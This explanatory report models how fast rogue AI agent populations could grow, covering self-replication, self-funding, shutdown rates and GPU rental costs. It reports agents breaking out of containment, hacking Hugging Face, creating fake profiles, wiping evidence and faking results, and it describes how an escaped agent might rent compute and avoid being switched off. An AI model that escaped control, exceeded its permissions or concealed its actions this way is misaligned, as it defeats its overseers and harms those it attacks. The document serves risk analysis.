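# Resource constraints on how fast rogue AI agent populations could grow

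## What a rogue agent population is and what it needs to grow

A rogue AI agent population is a set of AI agents that no person or company controls and that obtain their own computing power, money and hosting. Nobody has confirmed that one exists. Interest in them grew sharply in the summer of 2026, when agents under test at several organisations reached the open internet and acted against other people's computers. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. However capable such agents were, they would need machines to run on, and someone or something would have to pay for them.

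### Basic terms

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its weights, a very large file of numbers, store what it has learned, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model is called inference, and it requires graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model through accounts, charging by the amount of text it reads and writes. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

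An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as renting a computer, that a chatbot can only explain. *Agents of Chaos* examined OpenClaw, a free agent framework that connects a model to lasting memory, a schedule, messaging channels and tools such as a web browser.

An instance is one running agent with its own task and memory. A server here means one rented machine with enough GPUs to run a copy of the model's weights. Many instances can share a single copy, so a population of ten thousand agents might need far fewer than ten thousand servers. Servers are a better unit than instances for measuring growth because rent is charged per server. GPUs also differ in power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.

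A rogue agent is one that keeps operating without the permission or control of any person or organisation, whatever its motive. An agent that faithfully pursues its original task is rogue if nobody directs it any longer and nobody has agreed to its running. An agent that sends thousands of fraudulent emails from its owner's laptop is not rogue if the owner can still shut it down.

### Two kinds of replicator

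Agents can multiply in two ways, with very different costs.

The first kind has to copy the whole file of its own weights to each new server, and the server must have the hardware to run the model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, estimates that the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) take up about one terabyte, at two bytes per number.

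The second kind copies only its instructions and memory, and runs on a company's model through a paid account. OpenClaw agents work like this when they use a commercial model. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent's instructions, character and memory sit in plain text files that the software passes to the model or that the model reads when it starts work, and that a timer wakes the agent about every half hour. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another comes to about 50 kilobytes, or one twenty-millionth of the terabyte. Even a full megabyte of text takes about a second to upload over a slow home connection, while the weights would take nine days. Data centres have much faster links, so the transfer alone would not delay an agent of the first kind for long, but finding and paying for the GPUs would.

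The essay gives a harmless example of the second kind. A user asks her agent to copy itself to a rented machine. Overnight, the agent sets up the machine through her hosting account, copies its files across and starts a second instance. The rented machine can be small and cheap because the company that sells the model does the heavy computing. The essay credits RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, with the first description of this kind of replication.

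An agent that buys access to a model costs little to copy, but it depends on companies that can stop it. The model seller receives every request the agent makes and can refuse to answer. The host can close the machine, and payment firms can cut off the money. An agent with its own weights also needs a host and money, but no model seller can cut it off. When the essay appeared, only the most advanced models could sustain an agent over long periods, so a small number of companies could stop most of the agents that relied on sellers. An agent can change sellers, however, and as open-weight models improve, it can stop using sellers altogether by running one of those models on a rented server. It then becomes a replicator of the first kind, with the higher costs of running its own model.

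The two kinds of agent also pay for computing differently. An account-based agent pays mainly for the text it processes, so it can sit idle for days at very little cost. An agent that rents a GPU server pays the same for every hour it keeps the server, whether or not any work comes in. Irregular income is therefore a much smaller problem for account-based agents than for those that rent servers.

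*Personality Self-Replicators* treats the account-based kind as less dangerous but likely to appear sooner, and compares it to computer viruses. It also points out that the text files can change from copy to copy and that versions that spread faster will become more common, so a population's early growth rate may not predict its later one. It is unclear how strong this effect would be. Many changes to an agent's files would presumably make it worse at surviving, and selection would have little effect if hosts close most copies early.

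### Four stages from tool to self-sufficiency

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary AI tool could turn in stages into an agent that keeps itself running without human help. A self-sovereign agent works without live supervision, gets and spends its own resources, moves or copies itself between hosts, and adjusts when conditions change. It may still pursue the goal its developer gave it. It becomes rogue, in the sense above, once the developer has given up control of it and no one else has taken control.

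| Level | What the agent can do | Who pays | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsored tool | Carries out long tasks with tools | A human sponsor | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its passwords |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds and spends money, and earns enough to cover its costs | The agent | The host closes its machine or account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replicating | Sets up new instances and passes its memory and keys to them | The agent and its copies | Hosts close copies faster than new ones start |
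| 4. Self-modifying | Also tests and adopts changes to its own strategies, tools and code | The agent and its copies | No single party can easily stop it |

Two of the levels come with a numerical condition. For Level 2, over a day or a week or whatever period one chooses:

expected revenue ≥ inference + outside tools + cloud hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

For Level 3 the condition is a race:

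rate at which new copies start > rate at which others take copies down

Neither condition determines how fast a population would grow. An agent that only just meets the first condition survives but does not multiply. Before someone closes its server, it needs a surplus of spendable money to add another. The second condition holds whether a population starts eleven copies or a hundred for every ten it loses. The doubling time, meaning the time a population takes to double at its current growth rate, depends on the size of the surplus, how long an agent waits for it, and the rate of server closures.

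The order of the levels is only a rough guide. The agent in the essay's example copied itself at Level 1, on its owner's account. Copying is technically easy for an account-based agent, but present systems fall short on the funding that Level 2 requires.

Most of those systems are at Level 1. Qu and colleagues point to a few that have moved partway up, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete. Most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in one platform's rules could end that income. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long under realistic conditions, and they stated that no fully self-sovereign agent existed.

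Later trials had similar results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had run up about $2,800 in inference charges and $360 in other spending. They were far from covering their costs, though three days is short for any new business, and the trial cannot rule out that they would have earned something in three months. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a smaller case in which an agent did find a customer. In September 2026 the agent was emailing strangers in search of work to pay for its own inference, and Bronsdon hired it. It ran on iLands, a service where people set up agents to run independently and take commissions, and its host could switch it off.

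Qu and colleagues accept that self-funding is hard for now, but argue that an agent could manage it with one narrow line of work, without being profitable at everything or all the time. This is a fair reply to the claim that self-funding is impossible. It is a weaker argument for fast growth, because a narrow line of work may not have enough customers to support a thousand copies of the same agent.

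Whether a population is fully rogue also depends on who holds the earnings. If every copy draws on one wallet that the developer can empty, the developer still has a means of control. Giving each copy its own wallet removes it. Qu and colleagues also consider an intermediate arrangement, in which copies keep their own funds but pass part of any surplus to the developer. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Such payments would slow growth because the money could otherwise rent more servers.

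### What has happened so far

Much of the public argument about "rogue AI" conflates very different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in (gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system), breaking out (leaving the environment meant to contain the agent), full escape, and infiltration by an AI acting as an insider. The first two have happened, and Sourbut classes the other two as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

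In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, coordinating through an unsanctioned message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the case at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. By August the research organisation METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

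Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described full escape in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent could find a way to run on a cloud provider's GPUs, where its developer could not switch it off. Either the agent would be paying for the service, or the people paying would not know it was there. It might then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money.

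Several experts think the word "rogue" misdescribes what happened in the summer. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News republished, that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face hack a case of negligence. They may well be right about the causes, but growth depends less on how an agent escaped than on what it can pay for afterwards. An agent that got out through carelessness would owe the same rent as one that schemed its way out.

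As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed case of a self-sustaining rogue population, meaning a group of agents outside anyone's control that pay for their own computing and replace the copies they lose. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's stories about escaped AI into breaches of containment, badly configured tests, misplaced trust between an agent and its host machine, and a controlled study. None of these is a self-sustaining population. The lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring because people are not well placed to spot one. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do. A large population would probably have left traces by now, such as unpaid bills or complaints from victims, but a handful of agents covering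 their own costs might not have.

### What growth would require

For a population to grow, its agents would need all of the following:

- **Hardware.** Each agent needs a share of a GPU server, or else an account with a company that runs the model for it. Hijacked compute, meaning machines or model accounts used without the owner's consent, would remove the rent but not the need for a machine.
- **Earnings.** Income has to exceed running costs by enough to pay for the next server.
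- **Usable money.** A customer's payment is of no use to an agent until it can spend it. Qu and colleagues note that agents have no legal identity of their own and so have great difficulty using ordinary banks, which is why they expect such agents to depend on cryptocurrency and on sellers that accept it.
- **An accepted identity.** Many sellers and payment firms carry out customer identification, often called "know your customer" or KYC, to establish whom they are dealing with. The law does not currently recognise software as a person.
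- **Time before shutdown.** A server has to stay open long enough to earn back its own cost and contribute to a replacement.

A shortage of any one of these can limit growth even when the others are plentiful. A population with plenty of income does not grow if it has no way to spend the money, or if it loses servers as fast as it buys them.

Small differences in these inputs can greatly change the result. Going from one server to about a thousand takes ten doublings, which is a month if each doubling takes three days and twenty months if each takes two months. Slower growth gives hosts, payment firms and police far longer to act.

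Slow growth may also be harder to see. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes an account-based agent that harms nobody as looking like "just another cloud-hosted web app", and a few extra servers a month would hardly show amid legitimate use of AI computing. Whether people would notice such a population within days or only after months therefore depends on how fast it doubles and how large it must become before it stands out.

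## How earnings, costs and shutdowns set the doubling time

Qu and colleagues set a break-even condition, that revenue covers operating cost, and a replacement condition, that new copies start faster than old ones are shut down. A population can meet both whether it doubles every two weeks or every two years. A short formula can combine the three things that determine the doubling time, which are the surplus of revenue over cost, how long it takes to arrive, and the rate at which servers are closed.

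### What revenue has to cover

The five parts of operating cost that Qu and colleagues list include outside tools, meaning paid services such as other companies' models, and cloud hosting, meaning rented machines and storage. An agent that runs its own model on a rented GPU server pays for inference and hosting in one bill, so an estimate should count that bill only once. The list also includes transaction fees for sending cryptocurrency, which add up for an agent that makes many small payments.

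The remaining part, failed attempts, is easy to underestimate. An agent pays for computing whether or not anyone buys the result. If customers accept one job in ten, the payment for each accepted job has to cover the computing for ten. Long jobs are the most likely to fail, because an agent builds on its own earlier output and small mistakes near the start can spoil everything after them.

Qu and colleagues also point out that researchers lack comprehensive tests that measure revenue and cost together. An agent can finish a task and still lose money on it. The Bottleneck Labs trial recorded both, but its agents earned nothing, so it can't be used to estimate the margin of an agent that does earn money.

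Expected revenue is an average, so an agent can meet the break-even condition over a year and still run out of money in a bad month. A new server also has costs that an established one does not, such as set-up work and rent for the days before its first job, and any estimate of growth has to include them.

### From margin to growth rate

Suppose a population pays for all its servers at the start of a cycle and receives their earnings at the end. The cycle length, τ (tau), is the number of days between paying for a server and having its earnings ready to spend. The return ratio, ρ (rho), is a server's spendable earnings from one cycle divided by the total cost of getting and running it in that cycle. If ρ is 1, those earnings cover only the server's own next cycle, while a ρ of 2 means they also cover one additional server.

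Some servers close before they pay out. The shutdown rate, δ (delta), is the chance per day that the host or the authorities close a running server. If that chance is the same every day, a server lasts 1/δ days on average, and the share still running at the end of a cycle is:

s = exp(−δτ)

With a mean life of 100 days, for example, 74% of servers survive a 30-day cycle.

If a population starts a cycle with N servers, N × s of them survive, and their earnings pay for N × ρs servers in the next cycle. The population therefore multiplies by ρs every τ days, which gives:

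doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln(ρs)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The population holds steady when ρs is 1 and shrinks when ρs is below 1.

In this notation, the break-even condition is ρ ≥ 1 and the replacement condition, which is harder to meet, is ρs > 1. For example, if servers return $1.14 for every dollar spent over a 30-day cycle and last 100 days on average, each surviving server makes a profit, but ρs is 0.84, so the population shrinks by about 16% every cycle.

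The same formula can be written as a daily growth rate:

growth rate = ln ρ / τ − δ

Epidemiologists use a similar pair of measures. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* (Dushoff and Park, 2021) distinguishes an epidemic's strength, the number of new infections each case causes, from its speed, the rate at which the number of cases grows. For a server population, ρs is the strength and the daily growth rate is the speed. The paper shows that an intervention that removes cases at a constant daily rate reduces the epidemic's speed by exactly that rate. Shutdowns work in the same way, so growth stops once δ reaches ln ρ / τ. With a ρ of 2 and a 30-day cycle, hosts would have to close about 2.3% of servers a day to stop growth, which corresponds to an average server life of 43 days.

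The same calculation applies to ordinary companies, except that they don't face the shutdowns. Churchill and Mullins (2001), in *How Fast Can Your Company Afford to Grow?*, calculate the growth a firm can finance from its own operations based on how long its cash is tied up, how much cash each dollar of sales requires, and how much it generates. The first factor corresponds to τ, and the other two together to ρ.

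### Some illustrations

The values in this table illustrate how the formula behaves. They are not estimates of what real agents earn or how long real servers last.

| Return ratio (ρ) | Cycle length (τ) | Mean server life | Multiplication per cycle (ρs) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 days | No shutdowns | 2.00 | Doubles in 30 days |
| 1.14 | 30 days | No shutdowns | 1.14 | Doubles in about 159 days |
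| 2 | 30 days | 100 days | 1.48 | Doubles in about 53 days |
| 2 | 30 days | 20 days | 0.45 | Halves in about 26 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 20 days | 1.41 | Doubles in about 14 days |

The last two rows have the same return ratio and shutdown rate. With a 30-day cycle, fewer than a quarter of the servers survive long enough to pay out. With a 7-day cycle, about 70% do, and the population can reinvest four times a month. It would need a return ratio of nearly 20 to grow as fast with the 30-day cycle.

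### Which input matters most

When a population is close to break-even, its doubling time depends most on the return ratio. Halving the margin from 14% to 7% in the second row of the table would lengthen the doubling time from 159 days to 307. A thin margin also makes a population very vulnerable to shutdowns. At a ρ of 1.14 and a 30-day cycle, the population grows only if its servers last more than 229 days on average.

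As ρ rises, equal increases in it shorten the doubling time by less. Without shutdowns, raising ρ from 2 to 4 cuts the doubling time from 30 days to 15, but raising it from 4 to 10 only cuts it to 9. Cycle length (τ) therefore matters more when ρ is high. Halving τ has the same effect on growth as squaring ρ, which is a small step from 1.14 to 1.30 but a very large one from 4 to 16. A given percentage change in ρ affects growth more than the same percentage change in τ when ρ is below about 2.7.

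Current agents struggle to cover their costs, so the return ratio ρ is the first thing to estimate. If agents come to earn comfortably more than they spend, payment delays could limit their growth more than thin margins do. Shortening the cycle helps only up to a point, because the cost of setting up a server is fixed. It takes a larger share of a week's earnings than of a month's, which lowers ρ.

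Shutdowns lengthen the doubling time most for populations that are already growing slowly. Closing 1% of servers a day lengthens a 14-day doubling time to less than 18 days and a 30-day doubling time to 53 days. A population that would otherwise double every 159 days shrinks.

### How much the assumptions matter

The formula treats all earnings as money for more servers. If copies with a ρ of 2 passed a fifth of their surplus to the developer, ρ would fall to 1.8 and the doubling time would rise from 30 days to 35. Agents might also keep some money in reserve.

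One experiment suggests that selection could work against cautious agents. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, simulated a fleet of rented servers that share media files, pay their own rent and set up further servers. Fixed rules, not a language model, made the decisions. Each new server inherited a slightly altered version of its parent's caution setting, which determined how much money it kept after paying for a copy. While income was flowing, the less cautious half produced new servers about 50% faster, and they did not shut down more often when income stopped. The pauses were short, however, and Dogariu and Pouwelse think that long periods of scarcity might favour caution.

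The timing of income makes a much larger difference. In the formula, a server earns nothing until the cycle ends, so one that shuts down on day 29 has earned nothing. Suppose instead that the population still pays upfront for each 30-day rental, but income arrives evenly over those days and agents can spend it at once. With a ρ of 2 and no shutdowns, the doubling time falls from 30 days to 13. With a mean server life of 20 days, the population no longer shrinks, but it takes more than seven months to double. An estimate of τ should therefore reflect when money becomes available, which may be well before or well after the end of a rental period.

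Even with the right average interval, the formula underestimates growth if intervals vary. A mathematical result that *Temporal Course of 2014 Ebola Virus Disease (EVD) Outbreak in West Africa* applies to Ebola implies that, for a given multiplication per cycle and average interval, growth is slowest when all intervals are equal, as the formula assumes. When they vary, money that comes back early can be reinvested while the rest is still tied up. The effect is often small. In an Ebola-like example from Dushoff and Park, where each case causes 1.5 others after an average of 16.2 days and the intervals vary considerably, the epidemic grows about 7% faster than it would with identical intervals.

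The formula also allows growth by fractions of a server, but servers have to be rented whole. An agent on a single server with a ρ of 1.14 would have to save for eight cycles, or 240 days, to rent a second. Agents on a hundred servers could pool their money and add fourteen after one cycle. Very small populations may therefore grow more slowly than the formula predicts, especially when margins are thin.

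### Where growth stops

The return ratio is unlikely to stay constant. A thousand copies of one agent offer the same service to the same customers, so they have to cut their prices or go without work. Qu and colleagues expect agents that copy themselves cheaply to push down pay for standardised digital tasks, reducing their own income as well as that of human freelancers. They also expect profitable opportunities to fade as platforms change their rules and others respond. A population large enough to compete noticeably for GPUs would also push up its own rent, but it would probably run short of customers long before it reached that size.

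Growth stops when ρ falls until ρs = 1. Without shutdowns, this happens when servers only just cover their costs. With a 30-day cycle and a mean server life of 100 days, it happens at a ρ of 1.35, when each surviving server still earns 35% more than it costs. That surplus is then just enough to replace those that are shut down.

Suppose ρ starts at 2 and falls smoothly as servers are added, reaching 1 at 1,000 servers. With 30-day cycles and no shutdowns, ten servers become 75 after three cycles, compared with 80 if ρ had stayed at 2. After ten cycles there are about 910 instead of 10,240. If shutdowns limit the mean server life to 100 days, the ceiling falls from 1,000 servers to about 480. It is almost impossible to tell from the early figures where the ceiling is, so several months of steady doubling would be weak evidence that the doubling will continue. An agent could raise the ceiling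 by finding a new line of work.

Shutdowns may become more frequent as well. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population that grows by gaining access to computing resources and losing some of its agents over each interval. Their basic equation is:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

N is the number of active agents and dN/dt is its rate of change. An agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of existing agents disappears in each interval of length τ. As in the rental formula, a population of any size grows if gains exceed losses and shrinks if losses exceed gains. Crawley and Tanaka note that κ should fall if resources become scarce, and that μ may rise if larger populations are easier to detect; either change would lower the ceiling.

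Their main result, by contrast, is that a larger group may succeed more often if agents share discoveries and divide up the work, so that a small population shrinks while a large one with the same individual abilities grows. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses. With a modest benefit from collaboration, the population starts to grow once it has about 463 agents. Agents that rent compute might also benefit if shared experience reduced their failed attempts, in which case ρ would first rise with population size and then fall.

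Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory, and the threshold depends heavily on how much collaboration helps. They estimated that benefit from published results of one computer-security test, which covered groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents and did not involve adding agents to a population. Across the range of values they found, the threshold in their example varies from about 90 agents to nearly 1,800. It is reasonable to conclude that a small group's failure to grow does not prove that a larger one would fail, but there is little basis yet for saying how large a group would need to be to grow.

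### Money from a human

Starting money from a person can make a population grow quickly for a while, whatever the population earns. In one of Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulations, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet had no income, yet it grew to 33 servers within 25 days. That is about one doubling every five days with a return ratio of zero. The first server expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. The money paid for about 3,060 days of server time in total, and the early copying only determined how many servers shared that time.

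In another run, the researchers gave the servers artificial income set at ten times their rent, although the simulated payment network lost about half of it. The fleet grew to about 70 servers in 60 days. It then stayed between roughly 40 and 80 for the rest of the 510-day run, because the researchers paused the income whenever the fleet reached 60 servers and resumed it when it fell below 40. This is good evidence that automatic renewal and copying can continue for a long time when money is plentiful. The run did not test whether such servers could find paying customers, which Dogariu and Pouwelse leave to future work.

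Regular payments have a different effect from a lump sum. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) models unapproved AI agents inside a company, where both employees and some of the agents keep creating new ones. If the company removes agents faster than the agents create others, the number levels off once employees stop adopting the tools. If the agents create others faster than the company removes them, the number grows exponentially, however few employees there are.

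The same holds for rented servers. If a sponsor pays for ten new servers every cycle and ρs is 0.84, the population settles at about 64 servers. An outside observer could easily mistake it for a self-sustaining population, since earnings pay for most of its servers. Without the sponsor, the population would halve about every four months.

When ρs is above 1, more starting money lets the population start larger but doesn't change its growth rate. Ten times as much money puts the population 3.3 doublings ahead, which is about 100 days if it doubles every 30 days and about 17 months if it doubles every 159 days. Starting money also makes early server closures less likely to wipe out the population. With a ρ of 2, a 30-day cycle and a mean server life of 100 days, a single server has a 26% chance of closing before it pays out, and the population that descends from it has a 35% chance of eventually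 dying out. Starting with three servers reduces that chance to about 4% if they close independently, but if all three were with the same host, one decision could close them together.

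## What it costs to run an agent on rented hardware

For an agent that runs its own model, rent is the largest cost in the return ratio ρ. The rent per agent depends on how many GPUs the model needs, what they cost per hour, and how many agents share them.

### How model size determines the hardware

A model runs at full speed only if all its weights fit in the memory of the GPUs that serve it. The amount of memory is easy to estimate:

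memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Most models can run with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Converting the weights to 8 or 4 bits halves or quarters their size but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Working memory holds the model's record of the text it is processing. It grows with the length of that text and the number of agents the server handles at once. Developers measure text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average.

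A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory and leaves 26 GB free. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes running a model of this size on a single A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, and a model with 122 billion parameters on two H100s. The larger model's weights would take up 244 GB at 16 bits, but the two H100s have only 160 GB, so the model must have been compressed.

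A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Seven H100s could just hold it, but data-centre servers normally come with eight, for a total of 640 GB. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* also gives a figure of about eight H100s for a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model needs about two terabytes.

Real models are often larger than the formula gives because developers keep some of the weights at higher precision. A 4-bit version of an earlier trillion-parameter Kimi model takes up 658 GB, slightly too much for eight H100s (Willison, 2025). vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, a guide to running a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, lists minimum memory of 1,786 GB at 16 bits, 893 GB at 8 bits and 558 GB at 4 bits. According to PhalaCloud's *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8*, another 4-bit version of that model fits on eight H100s with room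 for roughly 400,000 tokens of text. On eight H200s, which have 141 GB each, it can handle the model's full million tokens. Models of this class therefore fit tightly on eight H100s, if they fit at all, and some need a more expensive server.

### The best open-weight models of late 2026

Most of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token. All the weights still have to be in memory, but these models run much faster than their total size suggests. The table shows several of the leading open-weight models in November 2026, with sizes and scores from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The score estimates general ability from many tests. The memory column shows the formula's result at 4 bits, excluding working memory.

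| Model | Parameters | Used for each token | Weights at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 341 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 387 GB | 327 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 276 GB | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 377 GB | 323 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 500 GB | 321 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 90 GB | 320 |

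Open models are close behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they can handle tasks of a given length about four months after closed models can. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's main index when it was released in July (Yicai Global, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Companies outside China also release large open models, including the French company Mistral, which released one in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

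Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, is also by far the hardest to run. At 1,400 GB, it is too large for eight H200s. It would need several linked servers or one with eight B300s, chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation with 288 GB each. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for production use of Kimi K3, which is the same size. That advice is for businesses with many users, and Moonshot AI has not published a minimum. A rogue population could probably use far fewer chips if it accepted slower answers.

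At the other end of the table, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores only one point less than a model more than five times its size. A 4-bit version would probably fit on two H100s, at a quarter of the rent of a full server. The two models may differ more on long jobs, where early mistakes do more damage, so failed attempts could offset part of the saving in rent. Agents trying to grow their population quickly would still have good reason to choose a smaller model than the best one available.

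### What a GPU costs per hour

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour by one measure and $3.53 by another. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the lower figure is an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs), with more weight given to providers' higher-volume rentals. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. The measures use different data and periods, so the gap between them is not simply a discount that customers can negotiate.

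Advertised prices also vary widely between providers. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists H200s at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour in early November. The median H100 price was $3.92 an hour, higher than in the October sample, but the two samples cover different providers.

Rental prices also depend on contract length. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a composite price that combines several kinds of rental and gives the largest cloud companies extra weight. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite for an H100 fell only from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the same months, the firm's price for a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* offers a likely explanation. Providers rarely change their posted prices for on-demand rental (rental without a long commitment), so the first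 sign of a shortage is a lack of available machines.

Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices for 28 November of $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. The H100 price is below the median advertised price that Sarı found earlier that month, but the other three are above their medians, so advertised prices should not be treated as an upper limit.

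The advertised price is probably the better guide for a newcomer renting a single H100 server, because the $2.74 index leans towards high-volume rentals. The lower figure is still a useful estimate of what a well-established population might pay.

### The shortage of 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% in five months, though until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, open-weight models and image and video generation, and to a jump in memory prices that delayed new servers. On the spot market, an H100 rose from $2.71 an hour in November to $3.12 in January, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*. The rental price of a B200 more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April (Tunguz, 2026).

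For a small buyer, availability was a bigger problem than price. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, the last month in its table. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and customers had already booked all the capacity opening before August or September.

Providers with more customers than machines could also demand longer contracts and larger advance payments. SemiAnalysis's prices for terms of three months or more assume that the customer pays 25% upfront. A one-year contract for eight H100s at $2.35 an hour each comes to about $165,000, with $41,000 due at the start. The provider has to trust the customer for the rest, so an agent with no credit history would presumably have to pay more in advance or look elsewhere, even before any identity check.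 If the provider then shut down the server, the agent might also lose its prepayment.

A waiting list for servers also slows growth, by lengthening the cycle. If an agent has to pay for a server three months before it can use it, a 30-day cycle becomes a 120-day one. With a return ratio of 2 and no shutdowns, the doubling time rises from 30 days to 120 as well. A population in the spring of 2026 could therefore have grown slowly even with plenty of money.

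Small buyers have found it easier to rent GPUs since then, although the evidence is mixed. In July, SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* still called access for renters other than the largest companies the market's most pressing problem. By early November, Sarı could confirm that 30% of H100 listings were available, compared with 15% for the B200 and 10% for the B300. The true shares may be higher, since many providers do not publish their stock.

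At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Brokers also told the publication that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). The price index for 28 November did not yet show a fall in the H100's price, which had risen 2.1% in a week.

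A split in the market may be part of the explanation. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that rents are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that do not need fast networking, while large, closely connected clusters are becoming more expensive. A population that adds one eight-GPU server at a time would rent in the cheaper part of the market. Scarcity would have held it back much more in March than in December, and another surge in demand could cause a new shortage.

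### The daily bill

Eight H100s rented at $2.74 an hour each cost about $526 a day, or $15,800 for 30 days. The table compares this with other hardware and prices.

| Hardware | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per day | What it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | $2.74 | $66 | A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits |
| Eight H100s | $2.74 | $526 | Many trillion-parameter models at 4 bits |
| Eight H100s, advertised price | $3.53 | $678 | The same models |
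| Eight H200s | $6.88 | $1,321 | The same models, with much more working memory |
| Eight B300s | $10.85 | $2,083 | Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits |

An agent could pay less by renting spot capacity, which the provider can take back when it needs the machine. Sarı found a typical discount of about 46% for the group of chips that includes the H100. With that discount applied to the $3.92 median, eight H100s would cost around $405 a day. Interruptions would reduce the saving, because the agent would have to find another machine and reload its model each time.

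### Sharing one server

If 50 instances share an eight-H100 server that rents for $526 a day, each instance's share is about $10.50. To reach a return ratio of 2 with no other costs, each would need to bring in an average of $21 a day in spendable money. Sharing lowers the rent per working agent only if there is enough work for all of them. If only ten had paying work, each of those ten would have to bring in $105 a day.

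Sharing a GPU is efficient because it spends much of its time reading model weights from memory, and it can use each read for several requests at once. In PhalaCloud's test of its 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, the server generated 75 tokens a second for a single user and 658 for 16 simultaneous requests, or about 41 each. The server produced almost nine times as much text, with each request running at a little over half the speed.

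At 658 tokens a second, a server could generate about 57 million tokens a day. Split among 50 instances, that is more than a million tokens each, or roughly 850,000 words, which is ample for most kinds of work.

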